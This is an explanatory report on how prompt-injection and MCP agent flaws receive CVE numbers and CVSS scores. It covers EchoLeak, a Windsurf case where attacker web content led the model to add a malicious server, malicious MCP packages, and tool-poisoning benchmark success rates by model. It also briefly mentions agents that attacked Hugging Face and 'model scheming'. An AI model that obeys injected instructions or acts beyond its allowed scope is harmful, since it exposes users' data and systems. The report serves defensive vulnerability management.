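The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a "root", an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign the number.

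Suppliers differ on whether to assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted products. Amazon assigned one to the Kiro Web flaw, and Microsoft assigned one in 2025 to EchoLeak, a data leak in its Copilot assistant. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve numbers for "server-side issues". It assigns them mainly for software it distributes, and only for flaws that are exploitable and important.

OpenAI's policy is difficult to reconcile with the ban on deciding by technology alone, but the rules leave it some room. CNAs "should" disclose and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk. OpenAI could argue that a flaw it has already repaired on its servers requires nothing from anyone else. Customers don't have to patch such a flaw, but one whose agent was open to attack for five months still has a risk to assess. The policy also doesn't settle whether a public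 flaw gets a number, because a supplier that announces in advance that it won't assign one has already used its right of first refusal, and the root has to decide.

The August revision lets a researcher's organisation assign a number to a flaw that is not yet public, without a formal dispute, if the supplier accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability but doesn't want to number it. The organisation must itself be a CNA with suitable scope. If the supplier denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the researcher still has to go through the dispute procedure.

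Assigning a number is harder when an agent combines several companies' products. A supplier that finds a vulnerability in a component it uses must give the component's supplier the first chance to assign a number, if that supplier is a CNA. The maker of the correspondence agent might attribute the flaw to the model, because it followed the stranger's instructions, and refer the case to the model's developer. The developer might answer that its policy doesn't cover model behaviour. A CNA that is unsure should lean towards assigning a number, but this wouldn't help if each company were sure that the flaw belonged to the other.

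### What the CVE Program's AI group concluded

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) show that the Board knew CNAs needed help with such cases. An AI working group formed that August had grown to 30 members and written a survey on which AI flaws should get numbers. At the meeting on 11 December, one Board member said guidelines were urgently needed because outside organisations might otherwise decide what CVE covers in AI.

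The Board also discussed hosted services at that meeting. Google had just announced that it would assign CVE numbers to cloud flaws that require no customer action, following Microsoft's example from June. Board members worried that other CNAs would misunderstand what this required of them.

The survey asked the group's members for their general views and about specific cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January report "surprisingly mixed results", so even specialists who had chosen to work on the subject disagreed. The group was also trying to clarify basic terms, including the difference between a model and a system. The distinction matters because "the model leaked data" can mean that a model reproduced something from its training or that the software around it emailed a file to someone, and these problems have different remedies and probably different owners.

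The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January record general agreement to publish the group's findings in a blog post, which would gather comments and prepare people for formal guidance. The post appeared on 18 February with input from CWE's AI working group, according to the CVE Program's minutes for the following day.

Keller summarises one of the group's early conclusions in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran. Prompt injections that only bypass a detection measure should generally not get a number, but those that produce a familiar security weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data, can. This applies the existing rule on imperfect defences to language models. By this standard, the price-list leak qualifies because it exposed files, while a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text does not.

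According to the CVE Program's minutes for 19 March, the post drew very little feedback, but the feedback it did draw seemed positive. By then the group was discussing two harder subjects: models with hidden backdoors and "model scheming", which the minutes equate with unintended behaviour. Scheming fits the definition of a vulnerability poorly, because a flaw that "can be exploited" implies that somebody exploits it. For example, nobody outside OpenAI had hijacked the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The second half of the definition, on behaviours that allow a policy violation, might still cover what those agents did, so a CNA would have to decide how much weight to give each half.

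In October 2025, the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and flaws in the way software loads saved models. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 1 October, the group told the Board that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. The Board broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website, which would probably help CNAs more than another definition.

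The programme's larger public discussion of AI has since been about the surge of ordinary flaws that AI tools now find. More than 700 people registered for its July 2026 forum on the subject (CVE Program, 2026).

### The case for numbering applications and not models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in September 2025, goes further than the working group. It describes a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application controls who can query it and how the answers are used. It places the exploitable flaws in that surrounding software, where they can also be fixed.

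Malicious code in a model file can run because the file format allows code to execute during loading. A safer format removes the danger without any change to the model, so the CVE number is assigned to the framework that used the unsafe format, not to the model.

NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE number. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model for a number to help users find and fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer is nearly always no, because any model that people can query freely is open to the same families of attack. A record for each model would repeat this without telling anyone what to install. In the podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, StackAware makes a similar objection to a CISA proposal for tracking model flaws with something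 like CVE, arguing that CVE already produces a lot of noise and that the unpredictable output of AI systems would add to it.

The Kiro Web record supports NVIDIA's position on who can act. Amazon itself could deal with the flaw, even though other companies had developed all five models.

NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is weaker. NVIDIA points out that in such an attack the database works as designed and the application is at fault for passing on a dangerous query. But the application's developer can prevent this with parameterised queries, and, as David C of the NCSC argues, nothing equally reliable exists for prompts. An agent's developer may have to remove a permission or add an approval step, which makes the agent less capable or less convenient for users.

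NVIDIA also writes that CVE exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The rules do recommend that CNAs consider whether flaws can be fixed independently, but mainly to decide how many numbers to assign. A CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix is available, so it should not refuse a number because a model has no patch.

Another rule is more useful for deciding where a flaw belongs. If a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the CNA has to determine whether there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, a single number covers them all. An agent that follows the rule David C credits to Willison and Bista has only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so it uses the model securely even when the model follows a stranger's instructions. By that reasoning,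 each agent that uses the model insecurely gets its own number, which is close to what NVIDIA wants. Someone who thinks there is no secure way would have to request one number for language models in general, which would not help anyone find an affected product.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training to plant a backdoor. The damage is then in a particular file that others can identify. The CVE rules already allow numbers for maliciously modified products, so this exception doesn't need a new rule.

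### What goes untracked

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and CWE suit static flaws in code but don't account for flaws that come from a model's behaviour or the quality of its training data, and it calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* instead proposes building new AI standards into the CVE Program, so that security teams have fewer identifier systems to monitor.

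According to Keller, without a shared number, reports of the same problem end up in blogs and separate advisories under different names. Security teams then can't easily identify duplicates, and scanners have no identifier to look for. Keller's example is a set of seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might have used to leak personal data. Issues like these typically get no number, although exposed personal data can qualify under the working group's own distinction.

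The critics' case is most convincing when a problem is specific to one model. Suppose a new release obeys instructions in retrieved documents much more often than its predecessor. Every agent built on it becomes easier to hijack when its owner upgrades, and the agents' makers may not notice. A single notice about the release could reach them all, while separate CVE numbers for each agent would be issued one by one, after somebody had attacked or tested each product. This case would also pass NVIDIA's second question, because users could respond by returning to the old release.

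The Kiro Web case suggests that such differences between models are real, since the same application was exposed with some models and, as far as the record shows, not with others. Developers who use the same five models in other products might have the same problem, but they won't find the record by searching for their own products, because it is filed under Kiro Web.

A notice about a model would be harder to write than a normal CVE record. Its author would need a repeatable test, and would have to decide how much more often a release must follow injected instructions before the increase counts as a weakness. General susceptibility to prompt injection wouldn't qualify, because all current models have it. A measured difference between two frozen releases might qualify. A CNA could assign it a CVE ID under the current rules if the CNA was willing to call the difference a weakness and the model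 a product.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained text classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. Fewer than 0.1 per cent, or about 300 at most, had a CVE number. This overstates the share of flaws without a number, because several discussions can concern the same flaw and some are presumably questions or false alarms. The study also sorted the problems it found into four themes: the model itself, data, external tools, and ordinary systems and software.

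### How many records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system had an "actor-critic" design, in which one part proposes a label and another criticises it. The labels were Non-AI, AI Supply Chain (traditional flaws in the software and components that AI depends on) and Adversarial AI (attacks on the AI itself). The system then matched the Adversarial AI records to a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute.

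| Label | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| Both together | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the rounded shares. They are consistent with the working group's view that most problems lie outside the model itself, in what surrounds it. However, they cover only flaws that someone chose to give a CVE number, and the rules for assigning those numbers favour flaws in ordinary software.

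The count for the smaller category, adversarial flaws, is also sensitive to classification errors, and Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier. If it had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the Non-AI records as adversarial, it would have produced about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole category contains. The ratio between the two kinds of AI flaw is therefore less certain than its decimal places suggest.

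Maugeri found that records with adversarial implications had become more common since 2024, but that some types of attack in NIST's taxonomy were still underrepresented. Maugeri concludes that current disclosure practices only partly capture adversarial threats, recommends more detailed records, and suggests that future classifiers also use the full advisories behind them. More detail would help human readers too. In the Kiro Web record, for example, only the prose description shows that the model mattered.

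Other counts vary widely, mainly because they define an AI vulnerability differently. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) used a narrow definition and found four vulnerabilities in 2024, all prompt injections, and thirteen in part of 2025. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* tracks more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 types of product and puts the actual risk of exploitation at 4.2 per cent.

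Counting the records labelled CWE-1427 is the easiest method to repeat for 2026. CIRCL lists 32 such records across all years, including the mislabelled IBM i flaw, while VulnCheck alone published 10,299 records of all kinds in about six months. But this count omits agent flaws that CNAs filed under ordinary weaknesses, and no count of CVE records can include flaws that suppliers fixed on their own servers without requesting a number.

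## MCP servers: faulty, malicious or working as designed

Counts of CVE records include only problems that somebody has accepted as a flaw in a product, so they miss many of the problems with MCP servers. The record for a programmer's mistake in a server looks much like one for Drupal. But a server built to steal data may never get a CVE ID, because its code does what its author wanted. Maintainers also describe some dangerous behaviour as intended, and any CVE ID for it then goes to somebody else's product.

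If the correspondence agent reached its mailbox through an MCP server, the company would have to watch for all of these problems, but it could rely on CVE data only for warnings about programming mistakes.

### Mistakes with a number and a fix

MCP Inspector, a tool for testing and debugging MCP servers, can start a server on the developer's computer. Versions below 0.14.1 accepted requests to start one without checking who sent them, so an outsider could run commands on that computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. The US entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), links to the code change and GitHub's advisory.

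The program mcp-remote connects an agent's MCP client to a remote server, which can supply a web address where the user should log in. Because mcp-remote handled that address unsafely, a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's computer. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), shows that the security company JFrog reserved the number on 23 June 2025 and published the details on 9 July. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), an entry in a public database for open-source software, lists the weakness and the score. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote*, by JFrog's researcher Peles, gives the fixed version.

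Anthropic's Git server lets an agent work with Git repositories, which are folders with a recorded history of changes. One of its tools could create a repository at any location the server could reach. Other tools could then work on folders that the owner had never meant to open to the agent. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68143*, the maintainers removed the tool that created repositories because they intended the server only for existing ones.

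| Product | Weakness | Severity | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596) | Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 9.4 | Below 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) | OS command injection (CWE-78) | 9.6 | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 0.1.16 |
| Git server (CVE-2025-68143) | Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6.5 or 8.8 | Before 2025.9.25 | 2025.9.25 |

The Git server had a related flaw. An owner could restrict it to one repository, but the server didn't check that later requests stayed inside that repository. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68145* reports that version 2025.12.18 added the missing check.

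The catalogues handle these cases well because the mistakes are in ordinary software. An attacker could exploit MCP Inspector or mcp-remote without manipulating a model. The Git server takes the folder's location from the model, so a malicious text could have caused the model to supply the wrong one. But a check in the server's code works whichever location the model supplies, so the maintainers didn't have to make the model more resistant to prompt injection.

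Developers can also guard against flaws like the one in mcp-remote by following the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, which forbids clients from opening login addresses through a command shell and requires them to reject anything except ordinary web addresses.

The Git server's flaw has a severity score of 6.5 under CVSS 4.0 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) but 8.8 under the older CVSS 3.1 in Intruder's *CVE-2025-68143*. The newer assessment lists no harm to the server itself and serious harm to other systems, while the older one lists serious harm without separating the two. A company that first patches every flaw scoring above 7 would prioritize this one only if its scanner used the CVSS 3.1 score.

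The CVE record also came late. The Git server's version numbers look like dates, which would put the fix on 25 September 2025. MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) gives 17 December as its publication date. Owners who followed only CVE data probably learned of the flaw about twelve weeks after the fix was released.

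The Git server belongs to a collection of servers that Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes as educational examples, not meant for production. The policy also excludes the repository from vulnerability reporting. The Git server's flaws still received CVE numbers, which was sensible because anyone could download the server and connect it to real files.

### A package with nothing to patch

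In September 2025, an MCP server called postmark-mcp began sending copies of its users' email to its developer without their knowledge. The server was available on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and let agents send mail through the email service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and that somebody had used its name.

The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied each message to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports that this version appeared on 17 September and that the exposed mail could include invoices and password reset links. ThaiCERT counts more than 1,643 downloads of the package before it was removed. The number of victims may differ, because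 one user can download a package several times and some downloads may have been harmless versions.

The usual remedy in a CVE record is to install a newer version. Anyone who did that with postmark-mcp in late September got the malicious code. There was no later version to move to, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advises avoiding the package. The entry lists no available CVE number but classifies the problem under CWE-506, which covers embedded malicious code.

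The public warning was a malicious-package advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dated 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. Google's open-source security team had reported the package to a shared collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and the OSV database took the report from there. The advisory lists the registry and the package, and gives 1.0.16 as the first bad version, with no version that ends the range. OSV keeps these advisories in the same database as its copies of CVE records, so a scanner can check a company's software against both. A scanner that uses only CVE data would not have flagged postmark-mcp.

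Such a company would also have missed the cleanup instructions. The Stack's *postmark mcp dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reports that the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer, but users still had to remove their own copies and change any credentials that might have leaked. Postmark also encouraged them to check their email logs. For the company with the correspondence agent, those logs would matter more than the package because they would show which customers' emails had gone to the third party.

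A CVE number might have been appropriate here, because the CVE rules allow numbers for maliciously modified products. But the same developer apparently wrote both the harmless versions and the malicious one, so a CNA would have to decide whether adding a backdoor to one's own package counts as modifying a product or as releasing malware.

That question is easier for a package with a similar name, @postman/postman-mcp-server. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) reported that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, had compromised the package and that the added code stole access tokens. When an attacker tampers with somebody else's software like this, the legitimate publisher can regain control and release a clean version that users have reason to trust. The fake Postmark server had no legitimate publisher who could do this.

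Both packages turned malicious after people had started using them, so a review at installation would not have helped. Companies can limit the danger by staying on a version they have checked, but this leaves them exposed to accidental flaws like the one in mcp-remote, whose users needed to update to version 0.1.16 quickly. They therefore have to decide on each update separately or trust the registry to remove bad ones.

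That trust looks misplaced for MCP registries. Researchers at the security company OX Security submitted a test package to 11 of them, and nine accepted it, according to the company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*.

### The dispute over starting local servers

The same researchers are better known for a dispute with Anthropic that became public in April 2026. The dispute concerns stdio, one way for an MCP client and server to communicate. The client starts the server as a program on its own machine and exchanges text with it directly, so the client's settings must contain the command that starts the server. If an application lets outsiders write those settings, they can run programs of their choice on the application's machine.

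OX Security traces this to the official SDKs, the ready-made code that developers use to build MCP software, which pass on the command without checking it. According to SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, the researchers also found that the command runs even if it fails to start a working MCP server. They argue that thousands of developers can't all be expected to add their own checks, whereas a single change by Anthropic would protect everyone who builds on its code.

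The researchers' best evidence is the number of developers who got this wrong. They ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had tried to prevent the problem by permitting only certain programs, but the researchers got around the restriction. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists several remedies they proposed. For example, the SDKs could block risky programs by default, or make developers turn on a "dangerous mode" before using commands that can vary.

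Anthropic declined. Flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival product, quotes a reply from the researchers' report in which the company called the behaviour an explicit part of how such servers work and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic itself has said only "expected" on the record. Other makers gave similar answers. LangChain said that application developers must check input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP said that stdio starts a program "by design".

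The Model Context Protocol project explains this position in its security policy. A server that runs on the user's machine can already do whatever the user's programs can do, so the SDK isn't designed to protect the client from it. According to the policy, stdio "is not a sandbox": it doesn't isolate the program it starts. The project still counts SDK flaws as vulnerabilities if, for example, they let someone bypass authentication.

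Anthropic has the better argument about where the CVE numbers belong. Under the CVE rule on shared functionality, each product gets its own number if there is a secure way to use the function. OX Security itself describes a secure way, letting users choose only from trusted commands set up in advance. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's own installation withstood the tests. Flowise's failure shows that a filter is easy to get wrong, but Flowise could have offered complete, fixed commands instead.

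The MCP Inspector case supports the same conclusion. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists it among the flaws with this cause, but its CVE record gives the weakness as missing authentication. The Inspector is designed to start programs, but it did so without checking who sent the request. The maintainers fixed that without changing stdio.

This doesn't make the design a good one. Many developers evidently didn't realise that a settings page for MCP servers could also be used to run commands, so it is doubtful that CVE's exception for well-documented and widely known defaults applies. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's only visible response was to change its guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution". That warning may help some developers, but it also strengthens the case for the exception, which makes the SDKs less likely to get a CVE ID even though their code hasn't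 changed.

### Who got a number

The table groups the products that OX Security reported by what came of each report. It leaves out three that the researchers haven't named.

| Outcome | Products |
|---|---|
| CVE number | GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat, Upsonic, Flowise, Windsurf, DocsGPT |
| Flaw reported, no number | LangFlow, LettaAI |
| Makers called the behaviour expected | Anthropic's MCP, LangChain's MCP adapters, FastMCP, browser-use, an Amazon project, NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, Gemini-CLI, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenHands, PromptFoo, Firebase Studio |

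Most of the CVE numbers went to applications, while the makers of the shared code rejected the reports. That is roughly what the CVE rule would produce, but the rule doesn't explain why DocsGPT has a number and LettaAI doesn't. OX Security describes nearly the same flaw in both, and each maker had fixed its own hosted service. People who run their own copy of LettaAI have no CVE number to look up. LangFlow has no CVE number either, although the researchers rate its flaw as critical and say an attacker needs no account.

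A CVE number didn't always lead to a fix. Of the ten flaws in a list that OX Security published with its findings, three are marked as patched and six as "Reported". For the other, in Upsonic, the maker added a warning. SecurityWeek writes that more than ten were patched, which doesn't match the list. The list also gives Jaaz the number CVE-2026-33224, which belongs to Bisheng, another company's product. The advisory lists Jaaz as CVE-2026-30616.

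Windsurf was the only coding tool to receive a CVE number from this research (CVE-2026-30615). When Windsurf processed web content written by an attacker, its model could change the MCP settings to add a malicious server, which then ran commands on the user's computer. The user didn't have to approve anything. OX Security found the same problem in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these tools ask for at least one approval before the settings change, so their makers don't regard it as a vulnerability.

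How much an approval is worth depends on what the user sees. According to OX Security, users of these tools can approve the change without knowing what it contains. The MCP project requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command in full, warn that it runs code on the user's system, and let the user cancel. A user approving an agent's edit to a settings file faces the same decision and needs the same information, although the edit isn't quite the same as one-click installation. If a tool hides the command, the user's approval is a weak reason to deny that the tool has a flaw.

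The Windsurf record is hard to use. MITRE assigned the number, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) shows "n/a" in the fields for vendor, product and version. The name Windsurf and the version, 1.9544.26, appear only in the prose, like the models in the Kiro Web record, so a scanner can't match them to an installed copy. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.0 and labels it CWE-77, command injection. A count of prompt injection flaws under CWE-1427 would therefore miss it, even though the description begins by calling it a prompt injection vulnerability.

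### What the published numbers measure

The dispute involved several large figures, but none of them measures how common faulty or malicious MCP servers are. OX Security cites more than 150 million downloads. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, which is probably where OX Security's figure comes from. The total is not a count of separate installations, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and one installation may include more than one of the three packages.

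The researchers also used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 7,374 publicly reachable servers that they considered vulnerable. Their figure of up to 200,000 is an estimate. Neither figure comes with a matching count of safe servers, so we can't calculate what share is vulnerable. The search also could not find servers that run only on a user's own computer, which is the setup stdio is meant for.

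The test of 11 registries has a clearer sample and method, but it measures how carefully registries check new packages, not how many bad ones they already offer. To estimate that, researchers would have to draw a random sample of servers, examine the code, and keep checking new versions for some months. Postmark-mcp, for example, would have counted as harmless in a single inspection before 17 September 2025.

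## Severity scores when an attack works only some of the time

Companies usually know of more flaws than they can repair at once, and many rank the repairs by CVSS score. A flaw like the one in the correspondence agent is harder to rank this way because one score has to cover every case. The damage depends on which files and tools a company has given its agent, and the message that extracted the price lists might have failed on a second try.

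### EchoLeak's score, step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. A social media post included in Intruder's database entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, describes how it worked. A malicious email could sit unread until somebody asked Copilot a routine question. Copilot would then retrieve the email along with other material, which an outsider could exploit to obtain the company's information.

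Microsoft published the CVE record in June 2025. The copy at GCVE (2025) contains a "vector", a line of abbreviations that records the answers to eight standard questions about the flaw. FIRST's specification for CVSS 3.1 assigns a weight to most of the possible answers.

| Input | What it asks | Microsoft's answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network | 0.85 |
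| Attack Complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
| User Interaction | Must another person take part? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Can the harm reach something under a different security authority? | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much secrecy is lost? | High | 0.56 |
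| Integrity | How far can the attacker alter data? | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability | Does the system stop working? | None | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Ease of exploitation: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
2. Combined harm: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568
3. Impact, when Scope is Changed: 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717
4. Score: 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3

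FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands by judgement, then adjusted the formula until it roughly reproduced those bands, accepting deviations of up to half a point. The formula's constants come from this fitting, so they don't measure anything.

Microsoft's vector also contains three optional answers about the situation at the time: no working exploit was known (a multiplier of 0.91), an official fix existed (0.95) and the flaw was confirmed (1). Multiplying 9.3 by these and rounding up gives 8.1. Databases normally display only the base score of 9.3.

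One of the eight answers, "None" for user interaction, is open to doubt. FIRST counts user interaction when someone other than the attacker, or a process that person started, has to take part. If somebody had to ask Copilot a question before the attack could work, "Required" seems at least as accurate, and it would lower the base score to 8.2. The newer CVSS 4.0 has a better option, "Passive", for users who take part without knowing it.

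### Whether the agent is a separate system

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave EchoLeak a score of 7.5, in the CVSS "High" band (7.0 to 8.9). Microsoft gave it 9.3, in the "Critical" band (9.0 and above). NVD's analysts agreed with Microsoft on six inputs but recorded Scope as Unchanged and Integrity as None. GCVE shows both assessments, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives only 9.3 and Intruder only 7.5.

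Scope accounts for more of the difference than Integrity. Setting only Scope to Unchanged makes the impact 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217 and removes the final multiplication by 1.08, so the score falls from 9.3 to 8.2. Changing Integrity as well lowers it to 7.5.

According to FIRST, Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms another that a different "security authority" protects. A security authority is whatever enforces access rules, such as an application or an operating system. Under this definition, Scope for Copilot could be Changed or Unchanged. Copilot is the faulty component, while the mail and documents existed before it and have their own access rules, which suggests Changed. But if Microsoft 365 controls access to both Copilot and the documents, they share an authority, which suggests Unchanged.

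The record doesn't include NVD's reasoning on EchoLeak. When NVD reviewed another organisation's scores, it replaced a Scope value of Changed with Unchanged because it saw "No identification of security boundaries being crossed". The short public description of EchoLeak doesn't identify such a boundary either.

The correspondence agent's Scope could be Changed or Unchanged, depending on how the company had assembled it. If the agent reached its mailbox through another firm's MCP server, an analyst would probably choose Changed. If the agent's maker had also built a private document store that only the agent used, FIRST's rule would put the store in the agent's own scope, so the analyst would choose Unchanged. The stranger's message could do the same damage in both cases, but the first would be rated Critical and the second High.

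FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) removes Scope and has separate metrics for harm to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent" systems. This suits agents better because most of the harm they do is to other systems, and an analyst can record it without choosing between two formulas. The analyst still has to decide which components belong to the agent. INCIBE lists the 4.0 score for EchoLeak as "Pending analysis", so there is no official score to compare.

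### One flaw, different permissions

A base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all deployments of a product. This assumption suits a web server, which does much the same job everywhere, better than an agent, whose access can vary between deployments. One company might let its agent read only public brochures, while another gives the same agent its price lists and a mail tool.

The environmental metrics in CVSS let a company replace any of the eight answers with one that fits its own systems. The company can also multiply the weight of confidentiality, integrity or availability by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on how much losing it would harm the company. The table applies these metrics to a hypothetical flaw in the correspondence agent that has the same vector as EchoLeak.

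| What the agent can reach | Change to the inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As in the published vector | None | 9.3 |
| Files whose disclosure would be catastrophic | Confidentiality counts 1.5 times | 10.0 |
| Only information whose loss would do limited harm | Confidentiality: Low | 7.2 |
| Nothing private, and nothing it can alter | Confidentiality and Integrity: None | 0.0 |

Scores from this method can therefore range from harmless to grave. But each company has to calculate its own, because only the company knows what its agent can reach. An employee who connects one more MCP server to the agent in the last row could raise the score from 0 to above 9 without any change to the faulty product. The company would have to recalculate whenever its agent gained a tool, and many companies may not have the current list of tools this requires.

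An environmental score also has no input for how often an attack works, so it can't show that the model follows the attacker's instructions in three trials out of ten. It can reflect lower expected damage, or an approval step that makes the attack harder.

### What the success rates look like

In researchers' tests, attacks using poisoned tools succeeded against agents anywhere from almost never to almost always. The highest success rates were against older models.

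*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) summarises two benchmarks from 2025. MCPTox tested 20 agents with three kinds of attack built around 45 real MCP servers, and reported success rates of up to 72.8 per cent. MCP Security Bench tested attacks at three stages of the exchange between agent and server. Both counted an attack as successful when the model issued a request for the harmful action, without confirming that the action took place.

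Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, put malicious instructions in tool descriptions and checked whether the attacks led to files being created or data being sent out. They ran 32 test cases five times on each of eight models in an isolated environment. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 72 per cent for Qwen3 32B to nearly 100 per cent for GPT-4o. These figures are approximate at best, because the paper also reports rates such as 99.8 per cent, which 160 yes-or-no trials per model can't produce. The benchmark appeared in May 2026, but its models date from 2024 and 2025, so it describes agents of that period.

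Two of their results matter for scoring. Attacks succeeded 95 per cent of the time through an altered version of a familiar tool and 83 per cent of the time through a new tool, although the model had equally little reason to obey either. Some agents also noticed the damage and repaired it, which could make a deleted file a minor incident, but an agent can't take back price lists it has already sent.

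Shaikh and Montaruli's own study, published in November 2026, is the most informative of the four because it varied the surrounding software as well as the model. It covered 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 12 set-ups and 45 attack scenarios. Eleven set-ups were frameworks, code libraries for connecting models to tools, and the twelfth called models directly for comparison. Each agent received an ordinary task, a legitimate MCP server, a malicious one and a folder with a planted secret. In the tests, run in July, the attacks succeeded 2,113 times, or in 22.9 per cent of the runs that produced a verdict.

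| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Capability alone evidently doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is. Liu and colleagues had argued that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more carefully, but the newer Claude models did far better than their predecessors. Mistral's models fit the argument better, since Mistral Large 3 did worse than both a smaller model and its own predecessor.

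The frameworks differed less. Nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The exceptions were AG2 (4.6 per cent), Pydantic AI (16.6 per cent) and smolagents (34.4 per cent). None of the 12 was designed to check tool descriptions for malicious instructions. Pydantic AI did better mainly because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked some of the test attacks. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed.

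But one model's rate can differ widely between set-ups with similar averages. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups, so a developer who switches frameworks can't assume the old result still holds.

The 22.9 per cent also includes events that differ in seriousness. In only 255 runs, or 2.8 per cent of those with a verdict, the secret verifiably reached the researchers' stand-in for the attacker. In many of the other runs counted in the 22.9 per cent, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the request but sent nothing on. A real attacker's tool might well have sent it, so 2.8 per cent probably underestimates theft. Anyone who quotes a success rate should say which of these events it counts.

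The two 2026 studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 carried out 90 per cent of the attacks in Liu and colleagues' test and 3.6 per cent in Shaikh and Montaruli's. The tests used different attacks and software, and may have used different versions of the model. A success rate for "DeepSeek-R1" therefore means little without a description of the test.

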